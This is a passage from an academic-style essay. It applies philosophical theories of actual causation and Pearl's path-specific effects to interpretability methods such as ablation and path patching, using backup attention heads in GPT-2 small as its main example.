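Şerban and Holm treat learning without LTP as evidence that LTP is not a constituent of learning, though they stress that such evidence is never conclusive. They note that the drug may have impaired the rats' movement, so that the first round of training only taught them to cope. It is also possible that a different change in the brain acts as a backup, supporting learning when LTP is blocked, while LTP supports it in untreated animals. Baumgartner and Casini's theory allows for this, because a part that drops out of one set may belong to another. To exclude LTP, researchers would have to search for sets that include it together with possible backups, so learning without LTP does not settle the question on this theory either.

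Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011) uses a different kind of set, adapted from J. L. Mackie's theory of causation. A part is relevant if it is necessary to a mechanism that is sufficient for a capacity, even though the part is not sufficient by itself and other mechanisms could have produced that capacity. If a structure has parts A, B, C and D, and only A, B and C are needed for a capacity on a given occasion, those three are relevant and D is not.

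Redundant parts are a problem for this account because System 1 would still produce its output if either P or B alone were removed. When P is present, B looks superfluous, like D, and when B is present, so does P. Counting a part as relevant if it belongs to *some* minimal sufficient set solves this, since P and B each form such a set on their own. Craver and colleagues suggest that this approach may help with redundancy, but say that nobody has yet worked out how to combine it with their own.

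Couch's own answer is that a kidney is necessary "in the circumstances", meaning the sequence of events that actually took place, not everything that could have happened instead. On that particular occasion, that kidney did the filtering. By this standard, P in System 2 would count, and B would not, because it did nothing.

But the capacity in his example is the particular quantity of filtering *done by that kidney*. The kidney is bound to be necessary for that, because no other kidney could do the filtering that this one did. The same reasoning would make name mover 9.9 necessary for its own contribution to the logit of "Mary". That is true, but it would be just as true of a head whose contribution made no difference to which name the model predicted.

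## Testing a part while its backup is held fixed: actual causation

Couch's answer about the kidney concerns what happened on one occasion. Philosophers call the causes of a single event its actual causes. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation (the example is from Halpern's 2015 paper, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). Actual causation is relevant to backups because it concerns which part produced the outcome, not whether the system could have managed without that part. McGrath and colleagues suggested using this framework to divide the credit between an ablated layer and the layers that compensate.

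In the standard example, a variation on Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

### Chains of dependence

The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory in *Causation* (1973). As Baltimore (2011) states it, one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other, and one event *causes* another if a chain of such dependences connects the two. The bottle's shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause under this theory only if such a chain connects them.

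The chain works in some cases. Take System 2 and add a step D between P and the output:

$$D = P, \qquad B = X \text{ and not } P, \qquad Y = D \text{ or } B.$$

Removing P turns B on, so Y does not depend on P. But if an experimenter removes only D, P stays on and keeps B off, so Y goes off. Y therefore depends on D, and D depends on P, which makes P a cause of Y. Lewis's argument, reprinted with his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, is the same. If the intermediate event had been missing, the first cause would still have been there to interfere with its rival.

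The chain breaks if D, rather than P, keeps B off. Removing D then turns B on, and Y does not depend on anything along P's route. Suzy's case is like this, because nothing stops Billy's rock from hitting the bottle until the bottle has shattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically. The chain can also break in transformers. A name mover's output reaches both the logits and the later backup heads through the residual stream, so deleting it from the stream deletes it for both.

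Lewis's chains of dependence also count some events as causes when they are not. Mueller gives an example from Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, yet the boulder did not cause the hiker to live. The same problem arises in System 2 when P is ablated. Removing P turns B on, and B keeps Y on, so by Lewis's chain the removal of P caused the output. Mueller expects dependence to carry across chains only rarely in neural networks, because one component usually influences another through many intermediate ones.

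### Holding the other routes fixed

In 2001 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed testing one causal path at a time. As Halpern describes the test, the experimenter picks a path from the candidate cause to the outcome and holds every variable off that path at its actual value. The candidate is a cause if, for at least one path, changing it then changes the outcome.

In System 2, the route from P to Y does not pass through B, which is at 0. With B held at 0, removing P turns Y off, so P is a cause. In System 1, B is at 1, so removing P changes nothing and P is not a cause.

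The test also fails to count X, the input of System 1, as a cause. Switching off X turns off both P and B, and Y with them, so X is a cause by the simplest test. But the experimenter has to hold B at 1 when testing the path through P, and P at 1 when testing the path through B, so X makes no difference along either path. Halpern uses a system with these same equations as a counterexample. The case matters for circuits because an early head may send the same signal through two later heads that do the same work. Hitchcock considered a looser version of the test in which variables off the path may move to other values within a "redundancy range". Halpern notes that this version solves the problem but has others.

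### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl let the experimenter hold any set of variables fixed, not only those off a single path. Their causal models have one equation for each variable and take some values, called the context, from outside. A transformer fits this framework without idealisation. The context is the prompt, the variables are the components' outputs, and the equations are the network's own computations.

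Let $A$ be the candidate cause, which may be one part or several. On input $u$ it has the value $a$, and the output $Y$ has the value $y$. In the version in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, whose journal version appeared in 2005, $A = a$ is an actual cause of $Y = y$ if three conditions hold:

1. $A = a$ and $Y = y$ are both true on input $u$.
2. The variables divide into a set $Z$, which includes $A$, and a remainder $W$, and there are values $a'$ and $w'$ such that
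   - (a) $Y(u \mid do(A = a',\, W = w')) \neq y$, and
   - (b) $Y(u \mid do(A = a,\, W' = w',\, Z' = z^*)) = y$ for every subset $W'$ of $W$ and every subset $Z'$ of $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for the actual values.
3. No smaller part of $A$ meets conditions 1 and 2.

$Z$ contains the process by which the cause works, and the setting $W = w'$ is the contingency. Condition 2(a) is the ordinary removal test carried out under that contingency. Condition 2(b) requires that, with the cause in place, the contingency does not change the outcome, whether the experimenter imposes all or only part of it, and even if some of the variables in $Z$ are reset to their actual values. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

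An earlier version, from 2001, did not require 2(b) to hold for every subset of $W$. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the flaw with an example. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the first gun is a cause of death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version rules this out because the prisoner lives, even with the first gun loaded, if the experimenter stops the third man from shooting and leaves the second man not firing. A head whose output no later component reads on this prompt is in the first man's position.

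Halpern's modified version of 2015 keeps conditions 1 and 3 but replaces condition 2. There must be a set $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

$$Y(u \mid do(A = a',\, W = w)) \neq y.$$

The experimenter may hold other variables at their actual values but may not set them to any other value. Condition 2(b) is then unnecessary, because returning $A$ to its actual value while the others stay at theirs reproduces the original run.

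### Verdicts on Systems 1 and 2

In System 2, the contingency is $B = 0$. Both versions allow it because it is B's actual value. Removing P then turns Y off, so P is a cause. B is not a cause under either version, because it is off and turning it on could never turn Y off.

Neither the 2015 version nor the 2005 version counts Billy's throw, as distinct from his rock hitting the bottle, as a cause of the shattering. The shattering depends on his throw only if Suzy doesn't throw, and the 2015 version does not allow that contingency because she did. The 2005 version allows it, but Billy's throw then violates 2(b), because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and the experimenter resets "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0.

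In System 1, P, B and Y are all on. The 2005 version allows the contingency $B = 0$. Removing P then turns Y off, and with P in place Y stays on whether B is on or off, so P is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B. The 2015 version allows only $B = 1$, under which Y stays on when P is removed. Removing both parts turns Y off, but removing either one alone does not, so the pair is the cause, and P and B are each "part of a cause".

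The table compares the tests. E, the side effect from the discussion of Craver's criterion, comes on with the input and has no effects of its own.

| Candidate | Simple removal | Hitchcock's test of one route | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, System 1 | no | no | cause | part of a cause, with B |
| B, System 1 | no | no | cause | part of a cause, with P |
| Input, System 1 | cause | no | cause | cause |
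| P, System 2 | no | cause | cause | cause |
| B, System 2 | no | no | no | no |
| E, either system | no | no | no | no |

The 2005 and 2015 versions differ less over System 1 than their verdicts suggest. Both verdicts rest on the same experiment, a run with P and B both off. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in the 2005 version, and he writes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the 2015 version. The advantage of the 2015 version is that it distinguishes a fire that either of two matches could have started from one that needed both, because it treats each match as part of a cause in the first case and as a cause by itself in the second.

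This gives McGrath and colleagues an answer in the simple case. In the intact run of System 2, P is a cause of the output and B is not. In the run after the ablation, B is a cause, as simply removing it shows. The causes differ because the two runs are different events, and the ablated run is not evidence against P's role in the intact one.

### Name movers and backups

The 2015 test is easy to run on a transformer, since an experimenter can record a head's output and replay it. Gong and colleagues in effect ran it on GPT-2 small when they removed the three name movers while holding the eight backups at their intact outputs. Measuring the direct effect is the same test with every other component held fixed. The table gives the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" under three choices of $W$. The last row is calculated by subtracting the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52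 from the intact difference of 2.57.

| Held at intact values while the name movers are removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.29 |
| The eight backups | 1.72 |
| All other components, and the final rescaling | 0.05 |

The Halpern-Pearl definition applies to events that either happen or don't, so we have to say which event we mean. Suppose that it is "the logit difference is at least 2". Removing the name movers alone leaves 2.29 and the event still happens, but with the backups held it doesn't, so the name movers are a cause. If the event is "the model prefers Mary", neither of the first two rows prevents it on average, and the third only just fails to. (The definition judges one prompt at a time, so strictly these averages would have to be replaced by separate runs.)

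Whether the backups count as a cause also depends on the event. They contribute 0.57 directly in the intact model, so removing them while holding everything else fixed would leave 2.00. This makes them a cause if the threshold is 2.2. If it is 1.8, removing them isn't enough to get below it, but removing the name movers while holding the backups fixed is. In System 2, the question doesn't arise because B contributes nothing.

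Reporting degrees of influence instead of yes-or-no events doesn't fully avoid this problem. Mueller responds to this suggestion by noting that researchers usually still apply a cutoff when deciding which components are in a circuit. Degrees also don't reveal redundancy, because a component's measured influence can be small for the same reason that a yes-or-no test misses it.

The result depends on which eight heads are held fixed. Holding the eight that Gong and colleagues' search method ranked highest reduced the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups. Random sets of eight reduced it by 0.27, but with a spread of 0.37, so some of them probably reduced it as much as the documented set did.

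The definition also covers parts that a test of direct effect misses. Suppose that an early head U switches P on and does nothing else. The test holds every other component fixed, including P, so U has no direct effect. If the experimenter holds only B fixed and leaves P free, removing U turns off P and then Y. The S-inhibition heads work mostly in this way, through the name movers.

### Preemption or overdetermination?

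Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, and the contingency test mostly supports this. But the label doesn't fit heads 9.0 and 9.7, which read nothing that the name movers write and so cannot respond to their removal. Their relation to the name movers is closer to what Mueller calls additive causation, in which each component makes its own measurable difference.

In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination, but he thought it could easily appear on narrow data. For example, if one neuron detects geography terms and another detects political terms, both might drive a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, either might be enough to drive the third neuron. More varied text would separate the two neurons.

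Evidence has since accumulated for structures like System 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats a circuit's connections as logical gates, including OR gates, in which either input is enough. It uses noising, which puts an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run, and denoising, which puts an activation from the normal run into the altered one. In System 1, noising P does nothing, but denoising P alone or B alone restores the output. In System 2, denoising B does nothing, because B's activation in the normal run is 0. A search that uses both interventions can therefore find a pair like the one in System 1 and, in principle, distinguish it from a primary and its dormant backup.

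The researchers compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by both methods. Deleting the circuits found by both methods damaged the model noticeably more, as we would expect if noising alone misses working alternatives. Across 30 random seeds, the circuits found by noising alone also varied more. This also fits, because a search that keeps only one of two interchangeable connections may keep a different one each time.

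*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) found that ablating single heads identified the parts of a copying circuit shortly after it formed. By the end of training, in models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, single ablations no longer identified any heads, and the paper concludes that the circuit had spread into redundant copies. Gupta and colleagues found complete compensation in Pythia at the same sizes. But single ablations would also fail if later heads took over only after an ablation, so the result fits preemption as well. A clear case of overdetermination would be two named heads, each sufficient on its own, with recordings showing that neither changes when the other is removed.

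### Letting in too much

Philosophers' main complaint about the 2005 version is that its free choice of contingency makes almost anything a cause. In a well-known example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has already decided against poisoning it, and the man survives. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of his survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned.

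The 2005 version gives equally odd results for votes. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory. Add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, and B's voters become causes, because if eight of A's voters had switched to the third candidate, one B voter doing the same would have produced a tie. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a head that promotes "John" could likewise become a cause of the model choosing "Mary".

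The 2015 version removes both results, since there was no poison and nobody voted for the third candidate. (The antidote and the assassin's restraint together still form a cause.) For this reason, *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the 2015 version, although it looks for causes among a network's inputs, not its components.

Holding variables at their actual values can still overstate a part's contribution. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so every version makes the antidote a cause of his survival, even though it only cancelled a danger that it had brought about.

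A similar problem arises with the negative name movers, which suppress "Mary" because the name movers promote it. If an experimenter removes the name movers while holding the negative heads fixed, the measured effect includes the part of the name movers' contribution that the negative heads normally cancel. In System 3, holding N fixed credits P with the whole of $x$, although P adds only $0.3x$ once N's response is counted. In GPT-2 small, the loss from removing the name movers is 0.85 with only the backups held fixed, but 2.52 with everything held fixed, including the negative heads.

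The remedy is to hold only the backups fixed and let the counterweights vary. The definition permits this but does not require it, since any $W$ is enough if changing the part changes the outcome while $W$ is held fixed. The experimenter therefore has to know beforehand which components are backups and which are counterweights. This requires examining what each contributes in the intact model.

The test is also hard to apply in practice, because checking a proposed $W$ takes one run but finding one may take many. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete under the modified version, which is easier than under the earlier ones but still intractable in the worst case. The search is manageable for the name movers, because only the other 23 heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to their removal. That gives $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, sets, not counting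 the MLP layers. For a head in the first layer, more than 130 heads can respond.

### How the modeller draws the variables

If the model of the rock-throwing contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, and the definition cannot distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl add variables for which rock hits. They conclude that, in general, arguing that one thing rather than another was the cause requires a model with a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. In System 2 that variable is B, and in a transformer the experimenter can read it directly.

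Adding variables to a model can also change the verdict without any change to the physical system. Halpern shows this for a forest fire with two sufficient causes, and the same method works for System 1. Suppose three new variables record whether only P is on, whether only B is on, and whether both are on, and Y is on if any of the three is 1. If we hold "only B" at its actual value of 0 and remove P, all three variables are 0 and Y goes off, so P is a cause by itself rather than just part of one.

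The verdict can also depend on which values a variable is allowed to take. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, then under the 2015 version Julie alone is the cause of Bob's death. If the least she could have given was half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had given less, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie might have done. He proposes that a candidate should count as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was.

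Ablation raises this difficulty because the choice of replacement value sets the range. Suppose a strong head and a weak one both support an answer. Zero ablation may remove enough of the strong head's support to change the answer without any change to the weak head. With a milder replacement, the answer may change only if the experimenter replaces both heads, and then the weak head is part of the cause. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the weak head is part of the cause just because they ablated the strong one differently.

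Halpern and Pearl regard the dependence on a model as a strength. It shifts the argument to which model better represents the situation, which is what people already argue about in court. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this dependence makes judgments of actual causation subjective.

In a neural network there is less to argue about because the equations are known exactly, but the experimenter still has to choose the size of the parts. Attention layer 10 contains a name mover, four backups and a negative name mover. An experiment that treats the whole layer as one variable, as the Chinchilla experiments did, cannot distinguish primaries from backups within it. The verdict's dependence on such choices does little harm if researchers report the components and the ablation with it, but "head 10.6 was not a cause" is incomplete without them.

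### What is normal inside a network

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper lets the modeller exclude settings that are too fanciful to consider. Suppose Billy promised to water Suzy's plant but didn't, and it died. His failure to water it is a cause, but formally so is Vladimir Putin's, unless the modeller excludes the setting in which Putin waters it. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) extends the theory with information about what normally happens, and concludes that causality must involve more than the structural equations.

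This is awkward for a network, which consists only of its equations. If ablation counts as abnormal because it never happens in ordinary use, a strict rule against abnormal contingencies would exclude every experiment of this kind.

It would also reverse the verdict on System 2. In another of Hall's stories, an engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way, and flipping the switch does not seem to cause the arrival. But if the model has a variable for each track, we can hold "the train is on the left-hand track" at 0 and put the switch back, and the train doesn't arrive, so the test counts the flip as a cause. Halpern rules out this test because a world where the train fails to take the left-hand track when the switch points there is less normal than what happened. System 2 with the input on has the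 same equations, since B comes on exactly when P is off. A world with P removed and B still off is just as abnormal, so the rule that stops the switch from counting as a cause does the same for P.

The rule also seems to threaten the verdict that Suzy's throw is a cause. Under the 2015 version, her throw counts as a cause only because of a world in which Billy throws accurately yet somehow misses. The 2005 version allows a more ordinary world, in which neither of them throws.

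A value in a network could be called normal if the component takes it on ordinary text. By this standard, it is probably quite normal for name movers and backups all to be inactive, since much text has no name to copy. Only their inactivity on this prompt is unusual. Alternatively, we could drop normality and treat the held-fixed run as a way to measure what P contributed, not as a description of something that might happen. That seems the better choice for components, because normality was introduced to match people's intuitions about assassins and trains, and nobody has comparable intuitions about attention heads. Without normality, however, the equations alone don't explain why Suzy's throw and the engineer's switch seem so different.

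### From one prompt to membership

An actual cause is a cause on one input, while a mechanism is responsible for a behaviour across many. To connect the two, a researcher can run the test on many prompts and count how often a part is a cause, or average the size of its effect, as Gong and colleagues did. The answer then depends on which prompts the researcher includes. For example, Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names on other text, where simply removing those heads may be enough to show that they are causes.

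Averaging over prompts, like averaging over animals, can also hide a division of labour. If two parts each suffice for the output on every prompt, neither is ever a cause by itself under the 2015 version, although both are always active. A researcher counting members should therefore also include parts that belong to a joint cause.

Being an actual cause is also not enough to make a component part of a mechanism. Halpern and Pearl note that oxygen is a cause of a forest fire if the causal model includes it as a variable, but not if it belongs to the background. In a transformer, removing an early component that prepares every token for later layers would probably change the answer on every prompt, whatever the task. By the definition, that component would then count as a cause of the transformer's preferring "Mary" and of everything else the transformer does. Holding backups fixed does not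 settle whether it belongs to the mechanism for this task, which is the same problem as with the bicycle's bottom bracket.

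## Testing a part along a single path: path-specific effects

Removing a primary while holding its backup fixed measures the primary's effect on the output along one path. In a standard medical example of the same question, researchers suspect that a birth-control pill causes thrombosis (blood clots), but the pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes clots more likely. A trial that compares women on and off the pill measures both paths together, so a pill that causes clots may look safe.

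*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the effect carried along each path in a way that also works for systems that do not simply add their inputs.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that a cause changes from $c$ to $c'$, and that it affects the output $Y$ both directly and through an intermediate variable $M$. Let $M(c)$ be the value that $M$ takes when the cause is at $c$. The natural direct effect is the change in the output when the cause changes but $M$ keeps its old value:

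$$NDE = Y(c', M(c)) - Y(c, M(c)).$$

The natural indirect effect is the change when the cause stays as it was but $M$ takes the value it would have had after the change:

$$NIE = Y(c, M(c')) - Y(c, M(c)).$$

"Natural" means that $M$ is held at a value the system would produce, whereas a *controlled* direct effect holds it at a value the experimenter picks. The two effects may differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and a treatment that helps this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because the untreated patient takes no aspirin and the treatment does nothing without it. If the experimenter supplies aspirin in both conditions, the treatment helps, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

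Let the cause be P, switching from on to off, and let the mediator $M$ be the backup B. The natural direct effect is then the change in the output when the experimenter removes P and holds B at its actual value. This kind of contingency test is therefore the same operation as measuring the direct effect.

In a system that adds up its inputs, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. In System 3, removing P has a direct effect of $-x$ and an indirect effect, through N, of $+0.7x$, so the total is $-0.3x$. In System 2, the direct effect of removing P is −1, and the indirect effect is 0 because switching B on while P is still on changes nothing. These sum to −1, but the total effect is 0.

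Pearl proved a relation that holds in every case:

$$TE(c \to c') = NDE(c \to c') - NIE(c' \to c).$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. In System 2, this means leaving P off and switching B from on to off, which turns the output off, an effect of −1. The total is then $-1 - (-1) = 0$, as it should be. B's response has no effect on the output while P is working but determines the whole output once P is off, so no single number describes the effect through B.

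Pearl also generalised these definitions to any set of paths. The experimenter chooses some of the arrows in the causal diagram. Each variable passes on its changed value along those arrows and its value from the unchanged run along all the others. The resulting change in the output is the path-specific effect. A variable can therefore pass different values along different arrows, which is impossible when whole variables are held fixed.

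### Path patching

Wang and colleagues brought this idea to transformers under the name path patching, and used it to trace the Mary-and-John circuit. To find out how one head, the sender, influences certain later components, the receivers, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on an altered sentence, with three unrelated names, and store the sender's output.
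3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from step 2, while holding all other heads at their outputs from step 1. The MLP layers recompute. Record what the receivers would now read.
4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receivers the input recorded in step 3, and let everything after them recompute.

If the receiver is the final logits, the experiment ends at step 3. Wang and colleagues use "direct" slightly differently from McGrath and colleagues, who froze the MLP layers too. If an MLP layer cancels part of a head's output, this reduces the head's measured direct effect in Wang and colleagues' version but not in McGrath and colleagues'.

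Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. They write out the whole network as one formula and give every path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream, becomes

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

If all four copies are the same, this is the original network. To test whether the second layer uses the output of the first, the experimenter replaces only $x_3$, the copy that feeds the path through both layers, with a different input. If the output stays the same, that path does not matter on those inputs. In general, the paths that are important under the hypothesis receive the original input, and the rest receive the altered one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is a path-specific effect in Pearl's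 sense.

The same expansion shows how the method handles the three toy systems. In each, $X_1$ is the copy that goes through P directly to the output.

| | Output, with one copy of the input per path | Output when only P's direct path is off | Output when P is removed altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $X_1$ or $X_2$ | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |
| System 2 | $X_1$ or ($X_2$ and not $X_3$) | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 1 |
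| System 3 | $X_1 - 0.7X_2$ | falls from $0.3x$ to $-0.7x$ | falls from $0.3x$ to 0 |

In System 2, $X_3$ is the copy that goes through P to B. Removing P sets both $X_1$ and $X_3$ to 0, which turns B on. Path patching changes only $X_1$, so B still receives the signal that P is working, and the output turns off. The method therefore detects P's contribution.

The test fails in System 1, where B is frozen at 1 and keeps the output on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the same failure for a behaviour that several identical components decide by majority vote. With five voters, a hypothesis that includes any three of them passes perfectly, because the three always agree and outvote the others. They conclude that their measure tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete.

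We can also run the test in the other direction, by starting with the input off and switching on one path at a time. This finds both P and B in System 1, and in System 2 it also finds the dormant backup, which denoising would miss. But it gives the same results for P and B in the two systems, so only the original direction can distinguish a backup that is already working from a dormant one.

### Is the contribution $x$ or $0.3x$?

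In System 3, path patching attributes the full $x$ to P, although removing P reduces the system's output by only $0.3x$. Both numbers are correct, and which one to use depends on what the researcher wants to know.

Someone who plans to delete P needs $0.3x$, because N will respond to the deletion whatever role the researcher thinks it has. Similarly, a woman deciding whether to take the pill wants to know her overall risk of a clot, taking into account the pregnancies she would avoid.

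Someone who wants to explain how the system produced its output needs P's direct contribution, $x$. The direct contributions, $x$ from P and $-0.7x$ from N, add up to the output, $0.3x$. If we instead measure each part by removing it, P contributes $0.3x$ and N contributes $-0.7x$, and their sum, $-0.4x$, does not equal the output.

The direct effect may also carry over better to new conditions. Pearl argues that the pill's direct effect on clotting is a stable biological relationship, whereas its total effect depends on marital status and whatever else affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant. Likewise, if N responded less strongly on some other kind of text, P would still contribute $x$, but the total effect of removing it would exceed $0.3x$. This assumes that P behaves the same way on the new text, which an experiment on one kind of prompt can't show.

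There is also a case against $x$. If N always cancels 70% of what P writes, P never contributes more than $0.3x$ to the output, so calling P a strong promoter of the answer is misleading unless one also mentions N. Ahmad and colleagues add that reading a component's contribution directly from the logits becomes less reliable the further the component is from the output, which they say is why earlier studies had found compensating components only in late layers.

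### When experiments cannot isolate a path

In patients and animals, some path-specific effects cannot be measured even with unlimited experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out which ones in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. AZT, pneumonia and antibiotics all affect survival.

Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. We need to know whether each patient would have pneumonia with AZT to work out its effect on survival, and whether the same patient would have had it without AZT to work out its effect on the antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness, because it has to take its value with AZT along one path and its value without AZT along another.

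An experiment can give each patient AZT or withhold it, but not both. The proof uses two imaginary populations that no experiment can tell apart. Applied to pneumonia, with equal numbers of three types of patient, they look like this:

| Type of patient | First population: pneumonia without AZT | First population: pneumonia with AZT | Second population: pneumonia without AZT | Second population: pneumonia with AZT |
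|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | no |

In both populations, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two-thirds get it with AZT, so every trial gives the same result in both. But AZT changes the outcome for every patient in the first population and only for type B patients in the second. The path-specific effect depends on this difference, so the trial data cannot determine it.

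Experiments are enough to work out a path-specific effect if there is no recanting witness and no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables. For instance, AZT causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Researchers could work out the effect AZT would have on survival without the extra painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

In System 2, P is a recanting witness if the cause under study is the input. To isolate the path from the input through P to the output, P has to affect the output as if the input were off, but affect B as if the input were still on. An experimenter who can set P directly avoids this problem, because P is then the cause rather than an intermediate. But the experimenter would still have to hold B at the value it would have had without the intervention. In a mouse, this would mean silencing one side of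 the premotor cortex while keeping the other side at the activity it would have shown on that trial without the silencing. That activity can't be observed, because the same trial can't be run again.

The problem does not depend on Pearl's way of stating it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids combining two conditions in one patient, so a future randomised trial could test all of its claims. The theory is closely tied to Pearl's definitions except where there is a recanting witness.

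Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream creates a recanting witness around every component of a transformer, since information always flows past a component as well as through it. This doesn't prevent measurement, because a network with frozen weights, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can be observed under both conditions. The experimenter can run the same prompt under each condition, store every activation, and give each path the value it needs.

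### Frozen parts in states the network never reaches

Even with full access, path patching in System 2 produces a state in which the input is on but P and B are both off, which the system's equations rule out. In a transformer, the frozen run combines a backup's activation from the intact run with a primary's activation from another prompt, and there may be no text that would produce both.

Rushing and Nanda worry that ablation in general puts a model into states it was never trained to handle, so the behavior a researcher observes may be an artifact of those states. They recommend path patching as one way to keep the disturbance small, because it changes what one path carries and leaves the others alone. But freezing the other paths also creates a combination of activations that would not occur in a normal run.

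How much this matters depends on which parts of the network receive the combination. If the experimenter freezes every other component, only the final sum and rescaling receive it, so there is little room for erratic behaviour. If the experimenter freezes only the backups, all the remaining later components read a residual stream that lacks the name movers' output but still contains what the backups wrote when that output was present. Freezing every other component therefore exposes less of the network to unfamiliar input than freezing only the backups, even though it looks more artificial.

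The choice of replacement values can also matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the text "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, and it predicted another number with a probability of 88.1%. They then replaced the outputs of all its heads with outputs from other inputs. The probability stayed at 88.1% when the replacements came from the same sentence with a different number, but fell to 26.9% when they came from the original sentence with random noise added. The noisy input may not represent a number at all, so the noise also disrupted whatever the heads do to recognise that a number should come next. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that nobody can say for certain which method better represents the true mechanism without knowing what that mechanism is.

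Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments measure what the later, responding component contributes inside the altered model, so they avoid freezing it at its intact value. They don't replace the direct effect, because they don't measure what the core would have contributed if the later component had not responded.

### Where path-level and whole-component results differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effects of noising and denoising each attention head in several models. In the denoising run, only the head carries information from the original sentence, so the result is the path-specific effect through that head. They proved that the noising result equals this effect plus an interaction term, which reflects how much the head's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

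The interaction can be almost as large as the effect itself. On the Mary-and-John task, with three unrelated names in the altered sentence, denoising name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any of the other 143 heads. Noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294, ranking it twelfth. The interaction was −2.281. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also ranked lower under noising, falling from between 4th and 12th under denoising to between 15th and 128th.

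In both System 1 and System 2, switching P on by itself turns the output on and switching it off by itself does nothing, so the interaction is −1. A large negative interaction is therefore a sign of redundancy, but telling the two kinds apart requires holding the backup fixed.

Denoising misses other parts of the circuit. All nine heads that detect the repeated name ranked among the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. Restoring one of these heads alone has little effect, because the altered sentence has no repeated name and the head depends on other heads being active. A researcher who used only denoising would find the best name mover but miss most of the heads that direct its attention.

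The two rankings agree better when the two sentences are similar. On a task where only a noun's number changes, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996 (1 means the same order). On the Mary-and-John task with unrelated names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The interaction also disappears when the later layers only add up what they receive, as in System 3. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small programs compiled into transformers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. So a method could do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

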